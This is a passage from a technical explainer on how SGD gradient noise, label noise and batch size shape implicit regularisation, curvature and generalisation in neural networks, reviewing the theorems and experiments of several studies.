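The match between the best penalty strength and the best learning rate is good evidence for the penalty, although the search covered only powers of two. The derivation doesn't justify expecting such close agreement, because the expansion requires ηN/B to be small, and ηN/B was about 24 at the best learning rate. The derivation also describes the average position over many batch orders, not a single run.

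A second experiment took n steps on each batch, with the learning rate divided by n. This leaves the usual SDE unchanged but divides the penalty by n. In a wider network trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16. Smith and colleagues concluded that the benefit of SGD does not come from the noise level in the SDE.

This seems to conflict with the SVAG experiments, where much shorter steps gave the same accuracy as ordinary SGD. But the uv valley suggests that both results could depend more on the drift than on the length of the steps. Repeating n small steps on one noisy label divides the drift by n, whereas SVAG increases the noise in each short step just enough to preserve the drift per unit of training time.

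### What the label-noise theorems prove

Blanc and colleagues proved the first general theorem about this drift. It applies to any smooth network with one output, trained on squared error with fresh label noise at each step. The drift reduces a penalty, the average squared length of the prediction's gradient, which equals the Hessian trace at a zero-loss minimum when the loss includes the factor ½. SGD stays near such a minimum only if no direction along the surface of zero-loss minima changes the penalty to first order. Otherwise, SGD moves away and the penalty falls.

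The theorem is local and guarantees a movement of order η^0.4 within η^(−1.6) steps. For η = 0.0001 and constants of 1, that is a distance of 0.025 in 2.5 million steps.

Their experiments showed much larger movements. In one, they trained small networks on 12 points in a plane. Ordinary SGD fitted the points with curves that depended on the initial weights. With label noise, the networks first fitted the points and then, much more slowly, straightened the curve between them. In one pair of runs, the length of the final curve was about 5.2 without label noise and 4.3 with it.

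Training with fresh label noise can be equivalent to ordinary SGD on a fixed dataset. If each label moves up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability, the equivalent dataset contains every input twice, with two different labels. Blanc and colleagues therefore suggest that data the model cannot fit exactly may produce a similar drift without added noise.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to long distances and larger learning rates. They write the penalty as λR, with strength λ = ησ²/B. Each Hessian eigenvalue h contributes

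−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2)

to R. This follows from the jitter calculation above if we keep the factor 2 − ηh instead of replacing it with 2. For small ηh, the contribution is h/4, which gives the trace penalty again. Near the stability limit, it grows without bound. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 10 contributes 3.5 instead of 2.5, and an eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15 instead of 4.75. A large learning rate therefore penalises the steepest directions disproportionately. Momentum multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), as it does the effective learning rate.

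If λ is small and the learning rate is clearly below 2 divided by the largest curvature, label-noise SGD started near a point of almost zero loss provably comes close to an approximate stationary point of L + λR, the loss plus a penalty. The number of steps it needs is at most polynomial in the required accuracy. This result doesn't guarantee that SGD finds the flattest minimum on the surface, because a stationary point can also be a local minimum or a saddle point of the penalty.

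One experiment tested the theory by starting ResNet-18 from two solutions that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but generalised poorly. The first came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The second came from training on random labels first and had a test accuracy of 48%. Training then continued from each with a batch size of 256 and a 20% chance of changing each label. The Hessian trace fell in both runs. The run from the first solution reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD, and the run from the second came within one percentage point of it.

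### Other kinds of noise

Li and colleagues derive the motion along the surface of minima for any noise covariance, over about 1/η² steps as the learning rate η approaches zero. For label noise, they recover the penalty on the Hessian trace. They apply this result to a linear model in which each weight is u² − v² and only k of the d inputs affect the target. For inputs of 1 and −1, the Hessian trace is four times the sum of u² + v² over all weights. The smallest value of u² + v² for a given weight is the weight's absolute value, so the drift leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to have few nonzero ones. Label-noise SGD therefore needs on the order of k ln d examples to find the true weights, while gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d.

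If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the penalty becomes the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues, and SGD also moves randomly along the surface. The modified loss favours no minimum in this case, because tr(Σ) is the same everywhere. The two theories differ because Li and colleagues assume independent errors, which build up into jitter, while the modified loss is derived for a short reshuffled epoch, in which the errors cancel before they can build up.

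For some kinds of noise, no fixed penalty determines which minima SGD favours. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which mini-batch SGD circles along the minima forever, which would be impossible if every lap had to lower the same penalty.

### When less noise means more curvature

With several outputs, the minimum with the least noise need not be the flattest. Suppose the label noise is independent between outputs, with variance σₖ² for output k. Near a minimum of the squared error, tr(H) is the sum of the outputs' average squared gradient lengths, and tr(Σ) is the same sum with the term for output k multiplied by σₖ². SGD can therefore lower the noise by reducing the gradient of a noisy output, even if the gradient of a less noisy one grows by more.

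Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solve this problem exactly in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. They find the minima with the smallest mean squared gradient. These are the minima that the modified loss favours when η is small.

A network that copies two inputs to two outputs shows what happens. Each input passes through its own hidden unit, with weight a into the unit and weight b out of it, so ab must equal 1 for each. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and the other weights are zero but still trainable. Then

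tr(H) = 2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²),

tr(Σ) = (σ₁² + σ₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(σ₁²b₁² + σ₂²b₂²).

The first term of tr(Σ) couples the two outputs. A weight runs from the second hidden unit to the first output, and although it is zero, its gradient contains the first output's noise multiplied by the second unit's activity. If the first output is noisy and the second is quiet, SGD reduces that activity by shrinking a₂. It must then increase b₂, which adds little noise because the second output is quiet, but adds a lot of curvature. With σ₁ = 1:

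| σ₂ | Noise trace, all a and b equal to 1 | Lowest noise trace | Hessian trace, all a and b equal to 1 | Hessian trace at lowest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.04 | 3.13 | 8 | 18.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8 | 146 |

In the last row, SGD lowers the noise by less than a third and raises the curvature 18-fold. As σ₂ approaches zero, the Hessian trace grows without bound.

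Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, all the minima with the least noise have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final curvature does not depend on the initial weights. If the noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs, these minima are also the flattest. Otherwise, the Hessian trace lies between constant multiples of √q and q, where q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the label-noise covariance. Both bounds also grow in proportion to the number of layers. The earlier theorems could not show this effect because they covered only networks with one output.

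### Evidence from other architectures

Xu and colleagues first tested a three-layer linear network with two outputs. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10 in both outputs, the Hessian trace settled at its theoretical minimum of 12. With 10 in one output and 0.1 in the other, the network became much sharper, and the formula gives a final trace of about 258. The sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to a full-batch gradient partway through. Progressive sharpening towards 2/η also occurs with full gradients, so this is strong evidence that noise causes the sharpening in the linear model.

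Xu and colleagues also trained small ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Most of these learned to imitate a larger random network of the same kind, and one ReLU network classified MNIST digits. Under both squared error and cross-entropy, the Hessian trace rose relative to the equal-noise case as the noise became more unequal. It levelled off when the inequality was extreme, which they attribute to runs that were too short.

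A weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers made the noise unequal by reducing it in some outputs, which also lowered the total noise. In the linear theory, the total does not affect the final solution. In a nonlinear network trained for a limited number of steps, however, less total noise could also weaken or slow the drift towards flat regions, which would produce the same result. An experiment that kept the total constant would separate the effect of unequal noise from the effect of less noise.

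Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models sharpen, since the next word is easy to predict in some contexts and very uncertain in others. They did not test this on text. Their theory assumes that SGD reaches a minimum of the modified loss, and does not describe how long that takes. It applies to small learning rates and does not explain training at the edge of stability, where larger steps might suppress the sharpening.

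### Noise covariance in sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat minima. At each step it first moves the parameters a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position. Practitioners have noticed that, oddly, SAM works better when the uphill move uses fewer examples and brings little or no benefit when the move uses the full gradient.

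Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, trace both to the noise covariance. Their clearest result is for a simplified version, in which the uphill move is ρg and g comes from m examples. If the same m examples supply the second gradient, it is approximately g + ρH_m g, where H_m is the Hessian of the loss on those examples. This is the gradient of their loss plus (ρ/2)|g|². On average, SAM therefore descends

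L + (ρ/2)|G|² + (ρ/2m) tr(Σ).

This has the same form as the modified loss of ordinary SGD for a large training set, with ρ/2 in place of η/4 and m in place of B. Splitting a batch of 128 into groups of 16 makes the covariance penalty eight times as strong. If the uphill move uses the full gradient, the extra term is only (ρ/2)|G|², with no covariance penalty. The standard version of SAM, which divides the uphill move by the length of g, has no such simple formula, but its penalty also tends to grow as m shrinks.

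Luo and colleagues tested the standard version by starting it at one of Damian and colleagues' poor solutions. With smaller m, the noise trace fell faster and the network escaped sooner. They also designed a variant whose uphill move gives more weight to examples with large gradients. In another comparison, the noise trace at the end of training was 572 for SGD, 198 for SAM and 178 for the variant.

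These measurements confirm that SAM lowers the noise. Luo and colleagues infer that the minima are also flatter by assuming that Σ is close to H, but this assumption often fails in trained networks. If the noise differs between outputs, as in Xu and colleagues' model, a minimum with a lower noise trace could have a higher Hessian trace.

### Comparing two minima in practice

To predict which of two solutions the noise favours:

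1. Measure the training loss and tr(Σ) at both, with the parameters frozen. Estimate tr(H) separately, by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1.

2. Compare L + (η/4) tr(Σ)/B. With η = 0.01, B = 100 and noise traces of 50 and 20, the penalties differ by 0.00075. The penalty can outweigh a difference in training loss only if that difference is smaller.

3. Check whether the run is long enough. In the uv valley, the imbalance u² − v² takes about B/(η²σ²) steps to fall by 63%. With σ² = 0.1 and the same η and B, that is 10 million steps. Other networks drift at different rates, but the dependence on η and B is a useful guide.

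4. Continue from a checkpoint once with SGD and once with the full gradient, at the same learning rate. If tr(Σ) falls only under SGD while the training loss stays level, noise is the likely cause. Track tr(H) as well, because it may rise.

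## Testing whether gradient noise improves generalisation

Gradient noise makes SGD favour some minima over others, but whether those minima generalise better has to be tested by experiment. Such experiments are hard to design because changing the batch size changes much more than the noise. Results up to late 2026 indicate that noise can raise test accuracy when a network is trained for many passes over a small dataset, though other forms of regularisation can have a similar effect. There is little sign of a benefit when each example is used only once.

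### The large-batch experiments of 2016

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, comparing batches of 256 with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They continued each run until the training loss stopped improving, and repeated each setting from five random starting points.

They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final parameters for the highest training loss. The box extends 0.001 × (|w| + 1) to either side of each parameter w. Sharpness is the rise in loss from the final parameters to that maximum, as a percentage of 1 plus the loss at the final parameters.

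| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
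| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In all but the speech network, training accuracy at the two batch sizes differed by at most half a percentage point, so the large-batch runs had not failed to fit the data. Keskar and colleagues concluded that small-batch noise pushes the parameters out of sharp minima, and that the flatter minima they reach generalise better.

Another experiment trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved a checkpoint after each epoch, and continued from every checkpoint with large batches for another 100 epochs. Continuations from the first few checkpoints gained nothing, but later ones reached good accuracy in flatter regions. This fits the idea that noise matters early in training, but the number of updates could also explain it. An epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 195 updates at B = 256 and 10 at B = 5,000, so five small-batch epochs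 add about as many updates as the entire large-batch continuation.

### Updates, learning rates and batch normalisation

Changing the batch size affects more than the gradient noise. A learning rate tuned for small batches is usually too low for large ones, and batch normalisation computes its statistics over more examples when the batch is larger. With larger batches, a schedule that lowers the learning rate after a fixed number of epochs also does so after far fewer updates.

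In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry corrected for these differences one at a time. They used SGD with momentum and compared a batch of 4,096 with a batch of 128, or 256 for the Wide ResNet. First they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes. Then they computed normalisation statistics over groups of 128 images. Finally they stretched the whole schedule so that both batch sizes took the same number of updates, which meant 32 times as many epochs for most of the large-batch runs. The table gives validation accuracy as they added each correction:

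| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Small normalisation groups | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.3% | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
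| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

With all the corrections, the large batch beat the small one in five of the six networks and came within 0.2 points in the sixth. For ResNet-44, the higher learning rate alone closed about half the gap.

The experiments also show why it is not fair to stop training when the loss stops improving. Training longer at the initial high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after the validation error had stopped changing, but the gain appeared only when the learning rate fell.

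These results show that a batch of 4,096 need not harm generalisation. They leave open whether noise helps, because the square-root rule restored the noise in each step to its small-batch level. Over equal numbers of steps, the large-batch and small-batch runs therefore receive about the same total random displacement.

Hoffer and colleagues explain the need for many updates by comparing training to a random walk over a rough loss landscape, where the distance from the starting point grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Their networks' weights did move away from their initial values at this rate. But Hoffer and colleagues also cite a later proof that logistic regression produces the same logarithmic growth when the classes are separable. Logistic regression has no rough landscape, so the growth is weak evidence for their explanation.

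### Changing the sharpness without changing the predictions

Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised a different objection, about sharpness itself, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves every prediction the same but can make the curvature as large as we like.

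In the two-parameter valley of the previous section, the points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) have very different Hessian traces but give the same predictions, and so the same test error. Keskar and colleagues measure sharpness within a box that grows with the size of each parameter. This reduces the difference between the two points, but the second is still 2.4 times as sharp as the first by their measure.

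Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine test error, though it could still help predict it among the minima that training reaches. Training with smaller batches tends to settle at lower sharpness, as Liao and colleagues confirmed in 2026 for networks at the edge of stability, but this does not show whether the lower sharpness improves accuracy.

In one of their own experiments, Keskar and colleagues trained the four convolutional networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images. This removed most of the accuracy gap between large and small batches, but much of the difference in sharpness remained. Large-batch accuracy was 1.1 and 1.5 points lower than small-batch accuracy in the two shallow networks, and 0.4 and 2.8 points higher in the deep ones. The large-batch minima remained sharp, with values from 104 to 469.

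### Equal updates with tuned learning rates

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared batch sizes at the same number of updates, tuning the learning rate separately for each. In their main test, they trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates, using SGD with momentum and normalisation groups of 64 images. They trained 15 networks at each learning rate and averaged the results of the best 12. The learning rates below include the momentum factor 1/(1 − β).

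| Batch size | Passes through the data | Best learning rate | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Accuracy hardly changes between batch sizes of 2,048 and 8,192, which agrees with Hoffer and colleagues' results at 4,096. It drops by two points at 16,384 and by almost five at 32,768, even though the training loss stays below its value at 2,048. Shorter runs at 16,384 did no better, so the extra passes through the data do not explain the drop at that size.

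This is strong evidence that very large batches can harm generalisation even with a tuned learning rate. It is less clear that weaker noise is the cause. The best run at batch size 16,384 had four times the η/B of the best run at 8,192, but was 2.1 points less accurate. Sampling without replacement reduces the noise at 16,384 by only 20% relative to 8,192, which doesn't offset the higher η/B. The weight decay was also the same at every batch size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether stronger explicit regularisation would have restored the accuracy. Shallue and colleagues, in an earlier study that Smith and colleagues discuss, argued that stronger regularisation could reduce the gap for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

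Some of their other comparisons are harder to interpret, because training with larger batches for the same number of updates takes more passes through the data. In an LSTM language model, test perplexity rose from 81.7 at B = 64 to 92.2 at B = 256, while training perplexity fell from 23.3 to 15.7. But training took 160 passes at B = 256 and only 40 at B = 64, and even at B = 64 test perplexity got worse beyond 56 passes, so ordinary overfitting could explain much of the difference. In an image autoencoder, test error rose by only about 2% when the batch size increased from 64 to 4,096.

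They also fixed the batch size at 64 and trained for between 50 and 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold as training got longer, but the one that gave the highest test accuracy only halved. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, only the initial one had to stay high. They conclude that noise early in training improves generalisation. However, a high learning rate also keeps SGD out of high-curvature regions, and this experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of noise.

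### Adding noise to large batches

A more direct test is to add noise to the gradient without changing the batch size, learning rate or number of updates. Hoffer and colleagues multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1. This reduced the generalisation gap between large-batch and small-batch training about as much as raising the learning rate did. Dropout and label noise, which give the covariance a different structure, did not reduce the gap.

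Wu and colleagues used a similar method to test whether the noise needs a particular distribution. Full-batch training gives each of N examples the weight 1/N, while SGD gives B of them the weight 1/B and the rest zero. They replaced SGD's weights with Gaussian random numbers that have the same mean and covariance. For 1,000 images and a batch of 50, the weights average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0045, so about 40% are negative. Full-batch training with these random weights still reached about the same test accuracy as SGD on clothing images, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Noise from other distributions also worked, provided it had a suitable covariance. SGD's benefit is therefore unlikely to depend on rare large jumps.

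They then added noise to large batches, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Batch size | Plain SGD | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.4% | – |
| 2,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| 5,000 | 59.2% | 76.5% |

The added noise recovered all of the lost accuracy, so noise can help a large-batch run. But the benefit was probably so large because the baseline was poor. Wu and colleagues tuned the amount of noise but describe only one learning-rate schedule for this network. Smith and colleagues trained a different network on the same images with a tuned learning rate, and its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points when the batch size rose from 512 to 4,096. A higher learning rate might therefore have recovered much of the 17 points without added noise.

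Mori and Ueda (2020) also report a benefit from noise in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*. They increased the noise without changing the learning rate or batch size, and large batches then generalised better than small ones.

The direction of the noise matters for training speed. Wen, Luk and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, started with a batch of 4,096 and added Gaussian noise with covariance (1/128 − 1/4,096) times the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. This raised the total noise to roughly that of a batch of 128. A ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 then trained almost as slowly as with a batch of 128. When they kept only the diagonal of the covariance, the total variance was the same, but training was nearly as fast as with the large batch without added noise.

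The term tr(CH) from the one-step expansion explains the difference. Suppose the noise covariance C equals H, with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Then tr(CH) is 3.62. Dropping the off-diagonal entries of C lowers tr(CH) to 2, although the total variance tr(C) stays at 2.

Wen and colleagues found that training with the diagonal noise gave roughly the same test performance as small-batch training in the same number of epochs. Diagonal noise had almost no benefit in Zhu and colleagues' escape experiment, perhaps because they added it only after full-batch training had fitted every image. If noise helps mainly at the start of training, that was too late for weaker forms of noise to have an effect.

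### Replacing the noise with a penalty

Noise could be a helpful but replaceable form of regularisation. Geiping and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training on the full batch with an explicit penalty in place of the noise, and concluded that good generalisation does not require random batches. The penalty experiment in the previous section supports this conclusion, since a penalty on mini-batch gradient lengths recovered most of the benefit of a high learning rate.

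This design can show that noise is unnecessary, but not that it has no effect in ordinary SGD, which lacks the explicit penalty. If the penalty copies the one that noise creates, its success supports the view that noise helps through this implicit penalty.

Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, propose a reason why such a penalty should help. Suppose a new example replaces one in the training set and training starts again. If the final parameters move by a small vector v, and the final gradient is close to zero, the expected gap between test and training loss is approximately

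½ × the average of vᵀHv.

With one parameter, a curvature of 4 and a typical movement of 0.1, the gap is 0.02. Rescaling the parameter changes the curvature and the movement in opposite directions, so the formula avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection. Lan and colleagues argue that the differences between mini-batch gradients during training estimate part of this sensitivity, and that SGD's drift towards small tr(Σ) reduces it.

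They illustrate the idea with a two-parameter problem. Every example's loss has a minimum at the same point, (7, 7), and one other peak or dip in a random place. By chance, some training sets have a second minimum that is deeper and wider than the shared one but disappears on new data. In their main illustration, SGD avoided this second minimum because the gradients differed between examples there. Averaged over many starting points, SGD's test loss was 5.3, compared with 11 to 14 for gradient descent with no noise or with noise unrelated to the data.

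The example shows that SGD can settle in a narrower minimum rather than a wider one and generalise better as a result. However, the researchers built it so that agreement between training examples indicates the right answer, which need not hold in a real network. Even in this example, SGD generalised poorly from some starting points.

A more realistic test used a small convolutional network trained on clothing images, with a batch size of 32 and tuned weight decay. Adding a weak penalty on the squared length of the mini-batch gradient lowered the average test loss over three seeds, so ordinary SGD noise did not provide all the useful regularisation in this network. A strong penalty could make the result worse at high learning rates, and training with the penalty took 2.2 times as long.

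### When the full batch does better

The newest direct test found no benefit from random batches in one setting. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (November 2026) studies CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, as it learns new classes from a few examples each. The paper compares SGD with the full batch, half of it, a quarter of it, and the full batch with isotropic noise. One experiment matches the number of updates, and another matches the number of examples seen. On Oxford-Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, the full batch remained best.

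That finding is limited to a few images and a model that already generalises well before fine-tuning. It still shows that small batches do not always have an advantage, and the matched designs rule out the usual objection that one side trained for longer.

The effect of gradient noise on generalisation may depend partly on explicit regularisation. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) analyses a theoretical model that uses only a fraction γ of the data for each update. With more data than parameters and no explicit penalty, the model has a single best solution, so using a fraction of the data slows training by a factor of 1/γ but does not change the final test error. With a penalty, the randomness also changes the final error. If real networks behave similarly, tests of gradient noise could give different results at different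 weight decays.

### When training sees each example once

Most of the image experiments above pass over the same training set many times, so the network can fit peculiarities of that set. Much language-model training makes only about one pass through its text. Each batch is then new to the model, and the loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, so noise has no gap between training and test loss to reduce. Noise could still move the model to a region where the loss later falls further, but that benefit would appear in the training loss too.

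In one-pass training, runs with different batch sizes can't be matched on both the number of updates and the amount of text. A run with eight times the batch size and the same number of updates trains on eight times as much new text, so it should do better whatever the noise does. Matching the text instead gives the small-batch run eight times as many updates.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas and colleagues (2023) studied one-pass training on image and language data. They found that small batches did not improve generalisation in this setting, and that their only benefit was using less compute per step.

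More recent work on language models also finds that small batches can help optimisation. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD can compete with Adam on models the size of GPT-2 if the batch is small and the momentum and gradient clipping are carefully tuned. This matches Marek and colleagues' finding that small batches narrow the gaps between optimisers. Both results could hold even if gradient noise did not reduce overfitting.

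However, the loss may not capture everything of interest. Merrill and colleagues' small-batch run did best at question answering despite a nearly equal final loss. But it also made four times as many updates as the large-batch run, so the noise may not be the reason.

### Judging a claim that small batches generalise better

1. Check what the comparison holds equal. Equal epochs give the small batch more updates, and equal updates give the large batch more passes through the data. A good study tries both, and includes shorter large-batch runs to rule out overfitting.

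2. Look for separate tuning at each batch size. The best learning rate should lie inside the range tested, not at its edge. Weight decay and other regularisation need tuning too, on validation data and not on the test set.

3. If the network uses batch normalisation, make sure that the normalisation groups have the same size in every run.

4. Compare the training losses. If the large batch also has the higher training loss, the problem may be slow or unstable optimisation. The claim is stronger if the large batch fits the training data at least as well but tests worse.

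5. Compare average accuracies over several seeds, not the best run at each batch size.

6. Note the batch sizes as a share of the training set. A drop at 16,384 out of 50,000 images is no reason to avoid a batch of 1,024.

7. Treat sharpness as a separate result. A flatter minimum supports the claim only if test accuracy improves as well, and preferably if the measure of sharpness does not change when the weights are rescaled.

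8. Look for an experiment that restores the noise without changing the batch size. If test accuracy recovers, noise can produce the benefit. To find out whether noise is necessary, try a retuned learning rate or an explicit penalty on the same large-batch run.

9. Count the passes through the data. Evidence from hundreds of passes over CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to a language model that reads its training text once.
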